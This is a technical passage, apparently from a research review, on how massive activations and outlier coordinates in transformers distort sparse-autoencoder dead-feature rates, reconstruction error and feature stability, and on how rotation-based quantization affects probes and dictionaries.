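The simplest fix is to start the shared bias b at μ instead of zero. The constant part then vanishes, so training no longer has to move the bias to μ. At initialization, without any auxiliary loss, this mean-centring reduced dead features from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 features also matched more known biological concepts in ESM3 (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 features (73).

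The ordinary mean can make things worse if a few tokens have extreme activations. These are the shares of dead features at initialization in the worst-affected layers of four models:

| Model | No centring | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
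| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, and a few extreme tokens barely move it. Using it instead of the mean should matter for any model with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has a value of about 2,557 in one coordinate. In texts of 128 tokens, this raises the coordinate's mean to about 20, although ordinary tokens have values near zero there. Subtracting the mean would therefore give every ordinary token an offset of about −20, which is roughly as large as the rest of its vector.

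Gao and colleagues' recipe already includes this fix, since it initializes the bias at the geometric median. Simon and colleagues initialized the bias at zero in their uncentred autoencoders. The death rates in those autoencoders show that an offset can leave features unused, but the problem is probably smaller for anyone who follows Gao and colleagues' full recipe.

Centring helps but is not enough when activations vary in only a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Features that line up with those directions take nearly all the top-k places, so centring only reduces the share of dead features at initialization from 96% to 73%. About 58% are still dead after training. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it prevents features from being dead at initialization for this reason. Features can also die during training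 if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

### Does this affect language models?

The evidence for the offset mechanism comes mainly from protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues included five language models, all small by current standards, and trained autoencoders on three of them (GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large). For all three, the autoencoders could be trained to have no dead features, because the offsets were small enough for training to revive the features that were dead at the start.

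Larger language models do have unused features, though not necessarily for the same reason. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) studied autoencoders that read attention outputs instead of the residual stream. Attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of their available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, and layers with a lower percentage had more dead features. In Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the features in a million-feature dictionary were dead. Initializing the features in the directions that the data mostly occupy, and using an optimizer that doesn't update inactive features, reduced this to below 1%. The paper also found that AuxK revived many features without improving the reconstruction much, so a dictionary with few dead features isn't necessarily a good one.

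Delisle and Tan counted how many residual-stream features in newer models fired on more than about 0.09% of tokens. They subtracted the mean in every case. The last column gives the result when they also removed PC1, the direction of greatest variance, before training.

| Model | Dictionary size | Features above the cutoff | Without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 96% | 99.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 80% | 88% |
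| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14,336 | 36% | 53% |

A feature for a rare concept can fall below this cutoff and still be useful, so the remaining features are not necessarily dead. But removing PC1 increased the number of features in use in each of these models, which suggests that massive activations leave part of the dictionary unused. This may be because Delisle and Tan subtracted the ordinary mean, which massive activations distort. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with the geometric median.

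### Why GPT-2 looks harmless by γ

About 97% of the raw variance in GPT-2's middle layer lies along PC1, and nearly all of that variance comes from the massive activation on the first token. This is consistent with GPT-2's γ being below 1, because γ compares the mean with the variation.

Suppose that texts have 128 tokens, that ordinary tokens vary around zero with a typical length of 1, and that the first token always has a length of 50 in one fixed direction. The first token adds about 50²/128 ≈ 20 to the variance and all the others together add about 1, so about 95% of the variance lies along the first token's direction. But the first token adds only 50/128 ≈ 0.4 to the mean, so γ is about 0.09. A spike on one token raises the variation far more than the mean, so it can hide a real offset on the other tokens.

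To avoid this, Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token before computing γ, which gives all tokens about the same length, but they train the autoencoders on the original activations. The normalization is valid for predicting death at initialization because multiplying a token's vector by a positive number scales all its pre-activations equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. In GPT-2, it raises γ by a median factor of 2.5 across layers. In DINOv3-7B, the factor reaches 17, and without normalization the layers with more dead features tended to have a lower γ.

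A feature is alive if it ranks in the top k on at least one token, so the 127 ordinary tokens can keep the dictionary's features alive regardless of the first token. A low γ therefore rules out feature death from a constant offset, but the first token can still dominate the squared error that the autoencoder is trained to reduce. Gao and colleagues scaled every input to length 1 before training, and they believe a main effect was to give first tokens less weight.

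## Why can a sparse autoencoder look more accurate than it is?

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the activations' variance it explains. Massive activations make this score misleading because they put most of the variance in one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is easy to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan measured ten language models and found that PC1 held between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

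Their standard autoencoder is a TopK model that allows 64 active features per token. For each language model, they trained several copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

### How the average hides the error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An autoencoder that explains 99% of the variance has an FVU of 1%.

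Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share that lies along PC1. The variance along PC1 is then w₁V, which leaves (1 − w₁)V for all other directions. The reconstruction error also splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squares of the two parts add up. Let FVU_PC1 be the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and let FVU_content be the same fraction for everything else. The total squared error is then

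w₁V · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)V · FVU_content

and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The autoencoders rebuild PC1 so well that it contributes less than 0.3% of their total error. Without that term,

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

The reported error is therefore too low by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁). With w₁ = 0.97, roughly the value for GPT-2, the factor is about 33, so a reported error of 0.4% corresponds to about 13% of the content. The exact figures on test text are slightly different:

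| Model | PC1 share (w₁) | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance, the highest of the five on this usual score, but it misses a third of the content, more than any of the others. Gemma's autoencoder scores lowest but misses less of the content than three of the others.

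The usual score can still rank two autoencoders trained on the same layer and tested on the same text, because w₁ is the same for both and the factor cancels as long as both rebuild PC1 well. But w₁ can change with the text. In longer texts, for example, the few sink tokens make up a smaller share of the total. For one released Pythia-160M autoencoder, the reported FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token chunks to 11.9% on 2,049-token chunks, while content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

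Qwen2.5-7B depends heavily on PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its mean, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But PC1 is a single number per token that can be computed directly from the activation, so rebuilding it accurately is no evidence that an autoencoder has captured anything else.

Content FVU also matches the effect on the model's predictions better than the reported score does. When the reconstruction replaced the original activation, perplexity rose by about 8% in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, although their reported errors differ by a factor of 15. In Qwen, it rose by 12%. The autoencoders are still useful. Using 64 principal components chosen separately for each token would give GPT-2 a content FVU of 36%, compared with 14% for the autoencoder.

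### The most important features do not recur

Massive activations also distort the ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan define a feature's importance as how much the model's loss rises when they set that feature to zero in the reconstruction. They count a feature as recurring if an autoencoder trained with another seed has a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

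The most important features recurred less often than features picked at random, even though one would expect the data to determine important features more firmly. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results.

The problem affects only the highest-ranked features. Across the whole dictionary, more important features recur slightly more often, and GPT-2's top 300 recur more often than average. But researchers tracing how a model computes something often start with the features that have the largest effects.

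The features responsible point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan call them tiles because several of them together cover PC1. Each dictionary has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. At most 2.6% of the tiles recur. Some dictionaries also contain a feature that points almost entirely along PC1, and that feature recurs in every run.

### Two features that cancel

Why would training produce tiles when one feature along PC1 could do the job? A small example shows that both solutions can be equally accurate. Let the first coordinate be PC1 and the second be everything else, and let the activation be (60, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 60 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features, A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.6, −0.8), each with coefficient 50:

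50 · (0.6, 0.8) + 50 · (0.6, −0.8) = (30, 40) + (30, −40) = (60, 0)

The parts outside PC1 cancel. This is what happens when one removes features:

| Features kept | Along PC1 | Outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 0 |
| A only | 30 | 40 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing B halves the PC1 value and leaves a value of 40 that was never in the activation. The later layers receive this false signal, so B seems very important, although A also represents everything that B represents.

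With a third coordinate, another run could learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. These features reconstruct the input just as exactly, but their cosine with A and B is only 0.36, so neither run reproduces the other's pair. A real activation vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which allow endless such pairs. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor any of these solutions over the others. On tokens with massive activations, the autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions that partly align with PC1.

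Delisle and Tan tested whether broken cancellation causes the damage. They took the top 50 features one at a time and removed either the part of the feature's contribution along PC1 or the rest of it. The table gives the increase in loss for each kind of removal, summed over the 50 features.

| Model | Whole feature | Part along PC1 | Part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
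| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |

Removing the outside part does nearly all the damage, even though it leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. Removing all 50 Qwen features together reversed the pattern. Removing only their PC1 parts raised the loss by 4.43, compared with 1.98 for removing only their outside parts. This matches the last row of the small example, where removing both features leaves no false signal but loses PC1.

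The instability depends partly on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a feature's value, only where it was active, with other positive values of the same feature instead of zero. With this method, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, up from 5.5%, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first position out of the loss also raised GPT-2's figure, to 70%, without retraining.

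### An apparent contradiction

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared features that recur in nearly every run with features that recur in almost none. Switching off the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even four times as many.

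The two results are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues drew features at random from each group, so a few dozen tiles would hardly affect their averages. PC1 was probably also much less dominant in their data. Their autoencoders explained about 89% of the variance. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance and the autoencoders had reconstructed PC1 well, they would have explained more than 97%.

Their work also shows that features can be unstable without a massive activation. In synthetic data, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders found the plane, but different runs described it with different features. This may be why removing PC1 does little to stabilize the dictionary as a whole. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44 to 68% of all features recurred even without PC1.

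### Penalising large coefficients

In the small example, the single aligned feature has a coefficient of 60, while the coefficients of A and B add up to 100. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients (an ℓ1 penalty) should therefore favour the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added an ℓ1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while content FVU stayed at 13.9%.

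The penalty worked, but not quite as the example suggests. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300, and these still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now found mostly the same ones. The penalty seems to determine which combination of features the autoencoder uses, rather than reducing the combination to one feature.

The same penalty can also switch off almost the whole dictionary, as it did in another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings. An alternative that needs no penalty is to initialize one feature along PC1. This reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one, but raised content FVU from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the size of the dictionary barely changed the number of tiles.

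Other types of autoencoder control sparsity differently. BatchTopK spreads its budget of active features over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold. A gated autoencoder decides separately whether a feature is active and how large its coefficient is. The oldest type uses a plain ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty. This is the share of the top 50 features that recurred:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with ℓ1 |
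|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Only the type of autoencoder that penalises the coefficients directly is stable in every model. The gated autoencoder penalises the gates but not the parameters that set only the size of the coefficients. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the coefficients, the gated autoencoder's figure for GPT-2 rose from 11% to 98%.

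Returning to the oldest type of sparse autoencoder makes reconstruction less accurate. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, it had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89% with about the same number of active features.

### Taking PC1 out

The more direct remedy is PC1 bypass. This method computes PC1 from the training activations, subtracts each activation's component along it, and trains the autoencoder on what remains. It then adds the original PC1 component to the reconstruction before the reconstruction goes back into the language model. The language model still receives the component it depends on, but the autoencoder no longer has to represent it.

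If the autoencoder is already trained, one can instead exclude features that point partly along PC1 from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded features whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. These made up less than 4% of the active features in every model. Excluding them from the ranking doesn't change the dictionary or its reconstruction error.

Both remedies make the top of the ranking far more stable. (The Llama figure for the standard ranking is lower than in the previous table because that comparison ranked fewer features and used different text.)

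| Model | All features | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1 bypass | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92% | 94.5% | 92% |

Bypass also improves the reconstruction, but the gain is large only in Qwen2.5-7B, where content FVU fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other models, content FVU fell by a relative 0.8% to 4.9%. The extra prediction loss caused by the reconstruction fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the other models.

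Qwen probably gains more because its standard autoencoder uses about 27 of its 64 active features on PC1-aligned directions even for ordinary tokens, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. But two thirds of Qwen's gain comes from the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors. On the remaining tokens, which are the relevant ones for someone who mainly wants to study ordinary words, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 15% in Qwen and 2% in GPT-2.

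Bypass has a small advantage because it uses the PC1 component in addition to the 64 active features, or 65 numbers in all. With only 63 active features, which brings the total back to 64, it kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models.

### Are the new top features more useful?

Delisle and Tan tested this by steering the model's choice between "is" and "are". From each top 50, they chose the five features that best shifted the verb. They copied these features' values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model both switched verbs and did not switch when the copied values came from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed.

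| Model | Standard ranking | Aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The success rates are low, but doubling the strength of the edit raised them to about 49% in GPT-2 and 73% in Pythia-1.4B, while the standard ranking stayed at zero. One feature accounted for almost all of the effect in each case. The remedies evidently let a useful feature into the top 50 that the tiles had kept out. They did not help in Pythia-160M, where every ranking scored zero on this test. On a second task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, the gains were tiny except in GPT-2.

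Bypass had mixed effects on automated interpretability scores. To produce these scores, one language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Delisle and Tan measured the predictions with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For the 100 most important features, bypass raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were smaller when the two language models swapped roles. AUROC hardly changed for randomly chosen features, so bypass brings the top features up to the level of the rest without making the dictionary easier to interpret overall.

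In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 after bypass. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the first token, which makes them easy to describe, so the higher score may have reflected trivial features.

Bypass barely changed accuracy on sparse probing, just as removing PC1 barely affected probes on the full activations. Delisle and Tan used the same text-classification tasks but trained each probe on 20 dictionary features, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. They chose the 20 features that individually best predicted the label, and tiles were probably poor predictors.

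Neither automated interpretability nor sparse probing measures a dictionary's quality very well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that dictionaries of random features match trained ones on both tests.

### Where the problem is small

The ranking was already reliable in the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 accounts for 70 to 78% of the variance. About 90% of their top 50 features recurred, well above the rate for the whole dictionary. But the reported error for these models is still too low by a factor of three to five.

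The effect also depends on the layer. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any remedy.

In GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its beginning-of-sequence token, dropping the first position stops PC1 from dominating. The understatement factor is then at most about 1.04, so the reported score is nearly correct. Some released dictionaries largely avoid the understatement because their makers normalized or filtered the activations. Vision models avoid it if they have extra tokens to hold the outliers.

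### Features that are active all the time

Many dictionaries also contain dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Like tiles, these look like faults, because a sparse autoencoder is meant to find features that are rarely active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied them mainly in Gemma-2-2B and found that most of the densest ones form pairs whose members point in almost exactly opposite directions.

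The pairing comes from the autoencoder. Its coefficients cannot be negative, so each feature can push the reconstruction in only one direction, and a quantity that varies both above and below its usual value needs two features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a version of this for one-dimensional data. When the sparsity penalty is small, the best dictionary has one feature if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposed features otherwise. The proof also rules out a third feature for a cluster of unusually large values. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative coefficients. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same result in synthetic data, where one direction with a signed coefficient replaced each pair.

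Dense features, such as those in a pair, reflect something in the activations and are not just a product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed all directions spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned hardly any dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

But this test cannot show that each dense feature is meaningful on its own. Tiles would pass it too, because PC1 is real and removing it makes them disappear. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues note that dense features may span the right directions without lining up with the quantities the model uses.

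Better evidence comes from what individual features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others, in the last layers, promote words that begin with a particular letter. Removing the direction of one pair of features changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalization scale. This suggests that the model uses that direction to regulate its confidence.

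In Gemma-2-2B, one pair of opposed features also reconstructs most of PC1, and no other dense features point mainly along it. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for the same model contain two features that align closely with PC1 and recur in every run. These may be such a pair. Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B thus seem to describe its dominant direction in a stable way, whereas those for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B tile it.

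Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, so some of the rest may still be noise. But deleting every dense feature would also discard real signals. It is safer to read an opposed pair as one signed quantity and check whether it recurs in a second training run. Tiles do not recur, and interpreting them one by one is a waste of effort.

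## Does rotation help probes and dictionaries?

Rotation, a common way to deal with outliers in 4-bit quantization, spreads each outlier over all coordinates before rounding. It helps probes and sparse autoencoders much less, because most of the distortions described so far depend on lengths and angles, which rotation preserves.

### How rotation shrinks the step size

Rotating a vector x means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d for a vector of d coordinates. Each new coordinate is the sum of all the old ones, some with their signs flipped, divided by √d. QuaRot chooses some of the flips at random.

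Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one with the value 60 and the rest with variance 1. After a Hadamard rotation, the outlier contributes either +0.94 or −0.94 (60/√4096 ≈ 0.94) to every coordinate. The other values mix into an approximately normal distribution with variance 1.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 60 | about 4.6 |
| 4-bit step size | 8.6 | about 0.65 |
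| Values that round to zero | nearly all except the outlier | about 17% |
| Rounding error, as a share of squared length | 53% | about 2% |
| Outlier's share of squared length | 47% | 47% |

The model's output stays the same because its weights undo the rotation. If a layer reads x through a weight matrix W and the residual stream now holds Qx, replacing W with WQᵀ gives the original result, (WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx. Matrices that write to the stream get an extra factor Q, so their outputs are rotated too. RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square, which rotation preserves. But its learned gains scale each coordinate separately, which gives different results before and after a rotation, so QuaRot first folds them into the next weight matrix. These changes are made once, before deployment, and add no work at run time.

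Inside the feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so changing the weights after it cannot undo a rotation applied before it. QuaRot instead rotates the neurons' activations during each run, just before W_down, the matrix that writes to the residual stream. With this method, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks when its weights, activations and cached attention keys and values were all quantized to 4 bits.

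Some rotations work better than others. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tried 100 random rotations on a 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy. Random Hadamard matrices mostly did better but still differed by up to 6 points. SpinQuant therefore trains the rotation to minimise the quantized model's loss, keeping the original weights fixed. With weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, average accuracy was 64.0, compared with 66.9 at full precision. Rescaling coordinates instead of rotating them only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights, according to *DFRot* (2024).

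### From deleted signal to noise

Rotation changes the character of the rounding error as well as its size. A wide step deletes most of the small values by rounding them to zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested how much this matters by rounding the residual stream to 3 bits at a single layer. They then measured whether the model could still copy a token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. These are medians over four model families:

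| Change to the residual stream | Copying accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.1% |
| Random noise as large as the rounding error | 68.1% |
| The rounding error with random signs | 69.5% |
| Rounding after a random rotation | 98.0% |

Rounding destroyed the ability, while equally large noise left most of it intact, so the damage must come from the pattern of the errors across coordinates. Rotation also makes the error smaller, so the last row combines two effects.

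Sathyanarayanan and Xu then rounded the input to every linear layer in five models, which is closer to how companies deploy quantized models. Without rotation, the average crest factor ranged from 7.5 to 47.2, depending on the model and the type of input. A full rotation reduced it to between 3.5 and 3.9, about the same as for normally distributed values. The inputs to W_down were the most extreme. At 4 bits, 93 to 98% of their values rounded to zero, which removed 19 to 31% of their squared length. After a full rotation, only 19 to 22% rounded to zero, which removed 0.5% of the squared length.

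The error also behaved more like random noise in rotated models. In rotated 4-bit models, random noise of the same size did 81 to 121% as much damage to copying as the real error did. In two unrotated 6-bit models, the noise did only about half as much damage as the real error. But when rotated versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B had to look up a value from a list in the prompt, noise did only about 60% as much damage as the real error, so some harmful structure in the error survives rotation.

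### When software rotates only in blocks

QuaRot's code can build Hadamard matrices for many widths but not all. Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked 42 popular open models and found that 10 have at least one layer input with an unsupported width. One workaround is to split the input into smaller blocks and rotate each separately, but this spreads an outlier only within its own block.

In Qwen3-4B, the input to W_down has 9,728 values, which split into 19 blocks of 512. Rotating each block separately shrinks an outlier by a factor of √512 ≈ 23, compared with √9728 ≈ 99 for a full-width rotation. A full-width Hadamard matrix can be built from Hadamard matrices of sizes 76 and 128, and for batches of 256 tokens or more, it takes about as long to apply as the blocks.

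| Qwen3-4B with 4-bit activations | Blocks of 512 | Full width |
|---|---|---|
| Crest factor of the input to W_down | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding error in that input, share of squared length | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Perplexity (7.90 at full precision) | 10.29 | 8.67 |
| Accuracy lost on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge | 11.2 points | 6.0 points |

The repair helps only if block rotation leaves large outliers. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the crest factor under block rotation was 4.8, the repair cut the TriviaQA loss from 3.8 to 1.8 points. It made no measurable difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the crest factor was already down to 4.1. Engineers can measure the crest factor before running any benchmark. In Gemma-3-27B, the residual stream has one of the unsupported widths, so a block rotation could leave outliers partly concentrated in the vectors that probes read.

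Perplexity is a less reliable warning sign because it understated how much factual knowledge the models lost. At the best quantization settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23%. Perplexity still ranked settings well. Within each model, the setting with higher perplexity also lost more factual knowledge in 33 of 34 pairs. The models mostly lost rare facts. With 4-bit activations, three of the four models lost less than a tenth of the correct answers that all three other models also gave, but over 40% of those that no other model gave.

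Training a rotation to lower perplexity can worsen another ability. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained a SpinQuant-style rotation for Qwen3-4B, perplexity fell from 10.29 to 9.73, but accuracy at looking up random tokens in the prompt fell by 6.2 points. TriviaQA accuracy rose by 2.6 points, so not every task got worse. A monitor may depend on information that barely affects perplexity, so it needs to be tested separately.

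### What rotation cannot fix

For any two vectors a and b,

(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a · b

Rotation therefore preserves dot products, and so also lengths and cosine similarities. These determine most of the quantities behind the problems in the previous sections.

| Quantity | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|
| Largest coordinate, crest factor, step size | Usually much smaller if there is an outlier |
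| Kurtosis across coordinates | Usually falls to about 3 |
| Cosine similarity | None |
| PC1 share | None, because PC1 turns with the data |
| Squared reconstruction error and FVU | None, if the dictionary turns too |
| γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ | None |

The last row holds because rotation changes the mean to Qμ, which has the same length as μ. The squared length of σ is the total variance, and rotation redistributes variance among the coordinates without changing the total.

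After rotation, two unrelated vectors that share an outlier of 60 still have a cosine of 0.47. An autoencoder trained on squared error still reduces its loss most by reconstructing PC1, and its reported error still understates the content error by the same factor. Before training, feature directions are random and equally likely to point any way, so a constant offset leaves the same expected share of features dead as it did without rotation.

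Rotation does not change the scores of many probes either. A difference-in-means probe rotates with the class averages, so every example keeps its score. A penalty on the sum of squared weights depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation preserves, so the best probe under that penalty is the old one, rotated.

Rotation also cannot spread a massive activation over several tokens, because it mixes the coordinates of one token at a time. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates. After a Hadamard rotation, every coordinate of that token is about 63 or 16 in magnitude, while ordinary tokens still have values of around 0.2. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the vector distorts an average over tokens as much as before. But it is harder to notice, because no coordinate exceeds the cutoff of 100 for massive activations.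 In a rotated model, unusually long vectors are therefore a better sign of massive activations than unusually large coordinates.

### Where rotation does matter

Methods that treat each coordinate separately give different results after rotation, and some get worse. Standardization is an example. Suppose the outlier coordinate is 60 on half the tokens and −60 on the other half, while the other 4,095 coordinates have variance 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the outlier down to the size of the rest. After a Hadamard rotation, every coordinate has the same variance:

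(3,600 + 4,095) / 4,096 ≈ 1.88

After rotation, standardization divides every coordinate by 1.37, and the outlier's direction keeps 47% of the variance. Standardization therefore no longer protects a new probe trained on the rotated model from the outlier. Undoing the rotation before standardizing restores that protection. Full whitening works with or without rotation.

Comparing ranks normally makes a shared outlier value of 60 almost harmless, but it has the same weakness after rotation. The outlier then shifts each coordinate by 0.94, in the same direction in both vectors, which raises the rank correlation to about 0.45. Fixed per-coordinate thresholds, such as the cutoff of 6 for outlier dimensions, also lose their meaning.

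Rotation also changes probes trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights. A probe with a weight of 1 on a single coordinate has a penalty of 1, while the equivalent rotated probe, with a weight of 1/64 on each of 4,096 coordinates, has a penalty of 64. Training on rotated activations will therefore favour a different probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that full linear probes can compensate for any rotation of their inputs, and adds that probes restricted to a few coordinates cannot.

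The optimizer can make the choice of coordinates matter even when the loss does not depend on it. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that rotating the coordinates simply rotates the path that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes. Adam's path depends on the choice of coordinates because Adam scales each parameter's updates separately. When they applied a random rotation to all the parameters of a small GPT-2 model together, Adam trained 16% more slowly. Rotating each neuron's incoming weights only among themselves caused no slowdown.

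Most autoencoders are trained with Adam or a close relative, so rotating their inputs can change which dictionary they learn. Rotation might also reduce dead features by letting the autoencoder's bias reach the mean activation sooner. If the mean is 1,000 in one coordinate, Adam needs about a million steps at a learning rate of 0.001 to bring the bias there. After a Hadamard rotation, the mean is about 16 in every coordinate, and Adam can adjust all of them at once in about 16,000 steps. This is only a calculation, and it ignores that some features learn the mean before the bias does. Initializing the bias at the mean is also simpler than rotating the inputs.

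### Why outliers sit in single coordinates

In theory, outliers should not line up with coordinates. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through full matrices, so a model could use any rotated set of coordinates equally well. In a stream with d coordinates, a large value along a random direction would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked what makes the actual coordinates special. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions.

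Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, because it treats coordinates separately. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, but the outliers remained. They then considered limited numerical precision, since a computer loses accuracy when it adds numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which counts against this explanation.

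In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. When all layers shared one rotation, outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute, but not in the residual stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models predicted text as well as the original. The layers seem to produce outliers together, and only when they work in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination, but they did not test another optimizer.

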